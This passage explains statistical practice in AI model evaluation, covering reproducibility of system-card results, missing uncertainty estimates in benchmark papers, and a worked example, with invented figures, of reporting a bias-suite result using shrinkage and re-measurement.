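Outsiders often can't repeat these measurements. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some headline results depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and about test questions that leaked into training data.

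Academic benchmarks have often reported less than this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That share is somewhat uncertain because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately on the questions overall. Practice may also have improved since 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly cautions that this doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise, but most of the papers gave readers no direct way to judge how much of a top result was luck.

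Even an interval can mislead if the questions are not a random sample, because an ordinary standard error accounts for chance variation in random sampling but not for a systematic choice of unusual questions. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their questions, while many used whatever data were easy to obtain.

### A worked report

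An evaluator could report the forty-axis example in two short tables. The first shows every result, grouped by size. A positive number means the model favours the first group named on an axis, such as women on the gender axis.

| Measured effect (points) | Number of axes |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | 3 |
| −4 to −2 | 6 |
| −2 to 0 | 11 |
| 0 to 2 | 11 |
| 2 to 4 | 6 |
| Above 4 | 3 |

The second describes the top result and how the evaluator found it. The figures are invented but typical of such a suite.

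| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Axes tested | 40, all chosen in advance, with one wording each |
| Prompt pairs per axis | 625 (standard error 2 points) |
| Largest effect, as measured | Gender, 6.1 points in favour of women |
| Same effect after shrinkage | 3.1 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) |
| Fresh re-measurement, 625 new pairs | 2.6 points (95% interval −1.3 to 6.5) |
| Both sources combined | 2.9 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.2) |
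| New pairs needed to halve the standard error of the re-measurement | 2,500 in total |

The combined estimate starts from the shrunken figure of 3.1, not the raw 6.1. It gives the shrunken figure twice the weight of the new measurement, because the shrunken figure uses the spread of all forty results and is therefore more precise. Averaging the raw 6.1 with the new measurement of 2.6 would give 4.4 and keep half of the original overstatement. The shrunken and combined intervals assume that the true effects follow a bell curve, and the report should state this. Readers who doubt that assumption can use the fifth row alone, because the re-measurement does not depend on it.

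A fair headline would be that gender ranked first of forty axes and that the model favours women by about 3 points, with the combined interval beside it. Any severe incidents belong in a separate list with the number of attempts and links to the transcripts, regardless of where their axis ranked.

The developer can use the last row to see how many more pairs a more precise estimate would need. Another 1,875 pairs would cut the standard error of the re-measurement from 2 points to 1. Doing the same for the whole suite would take 75,000 additional pairs.
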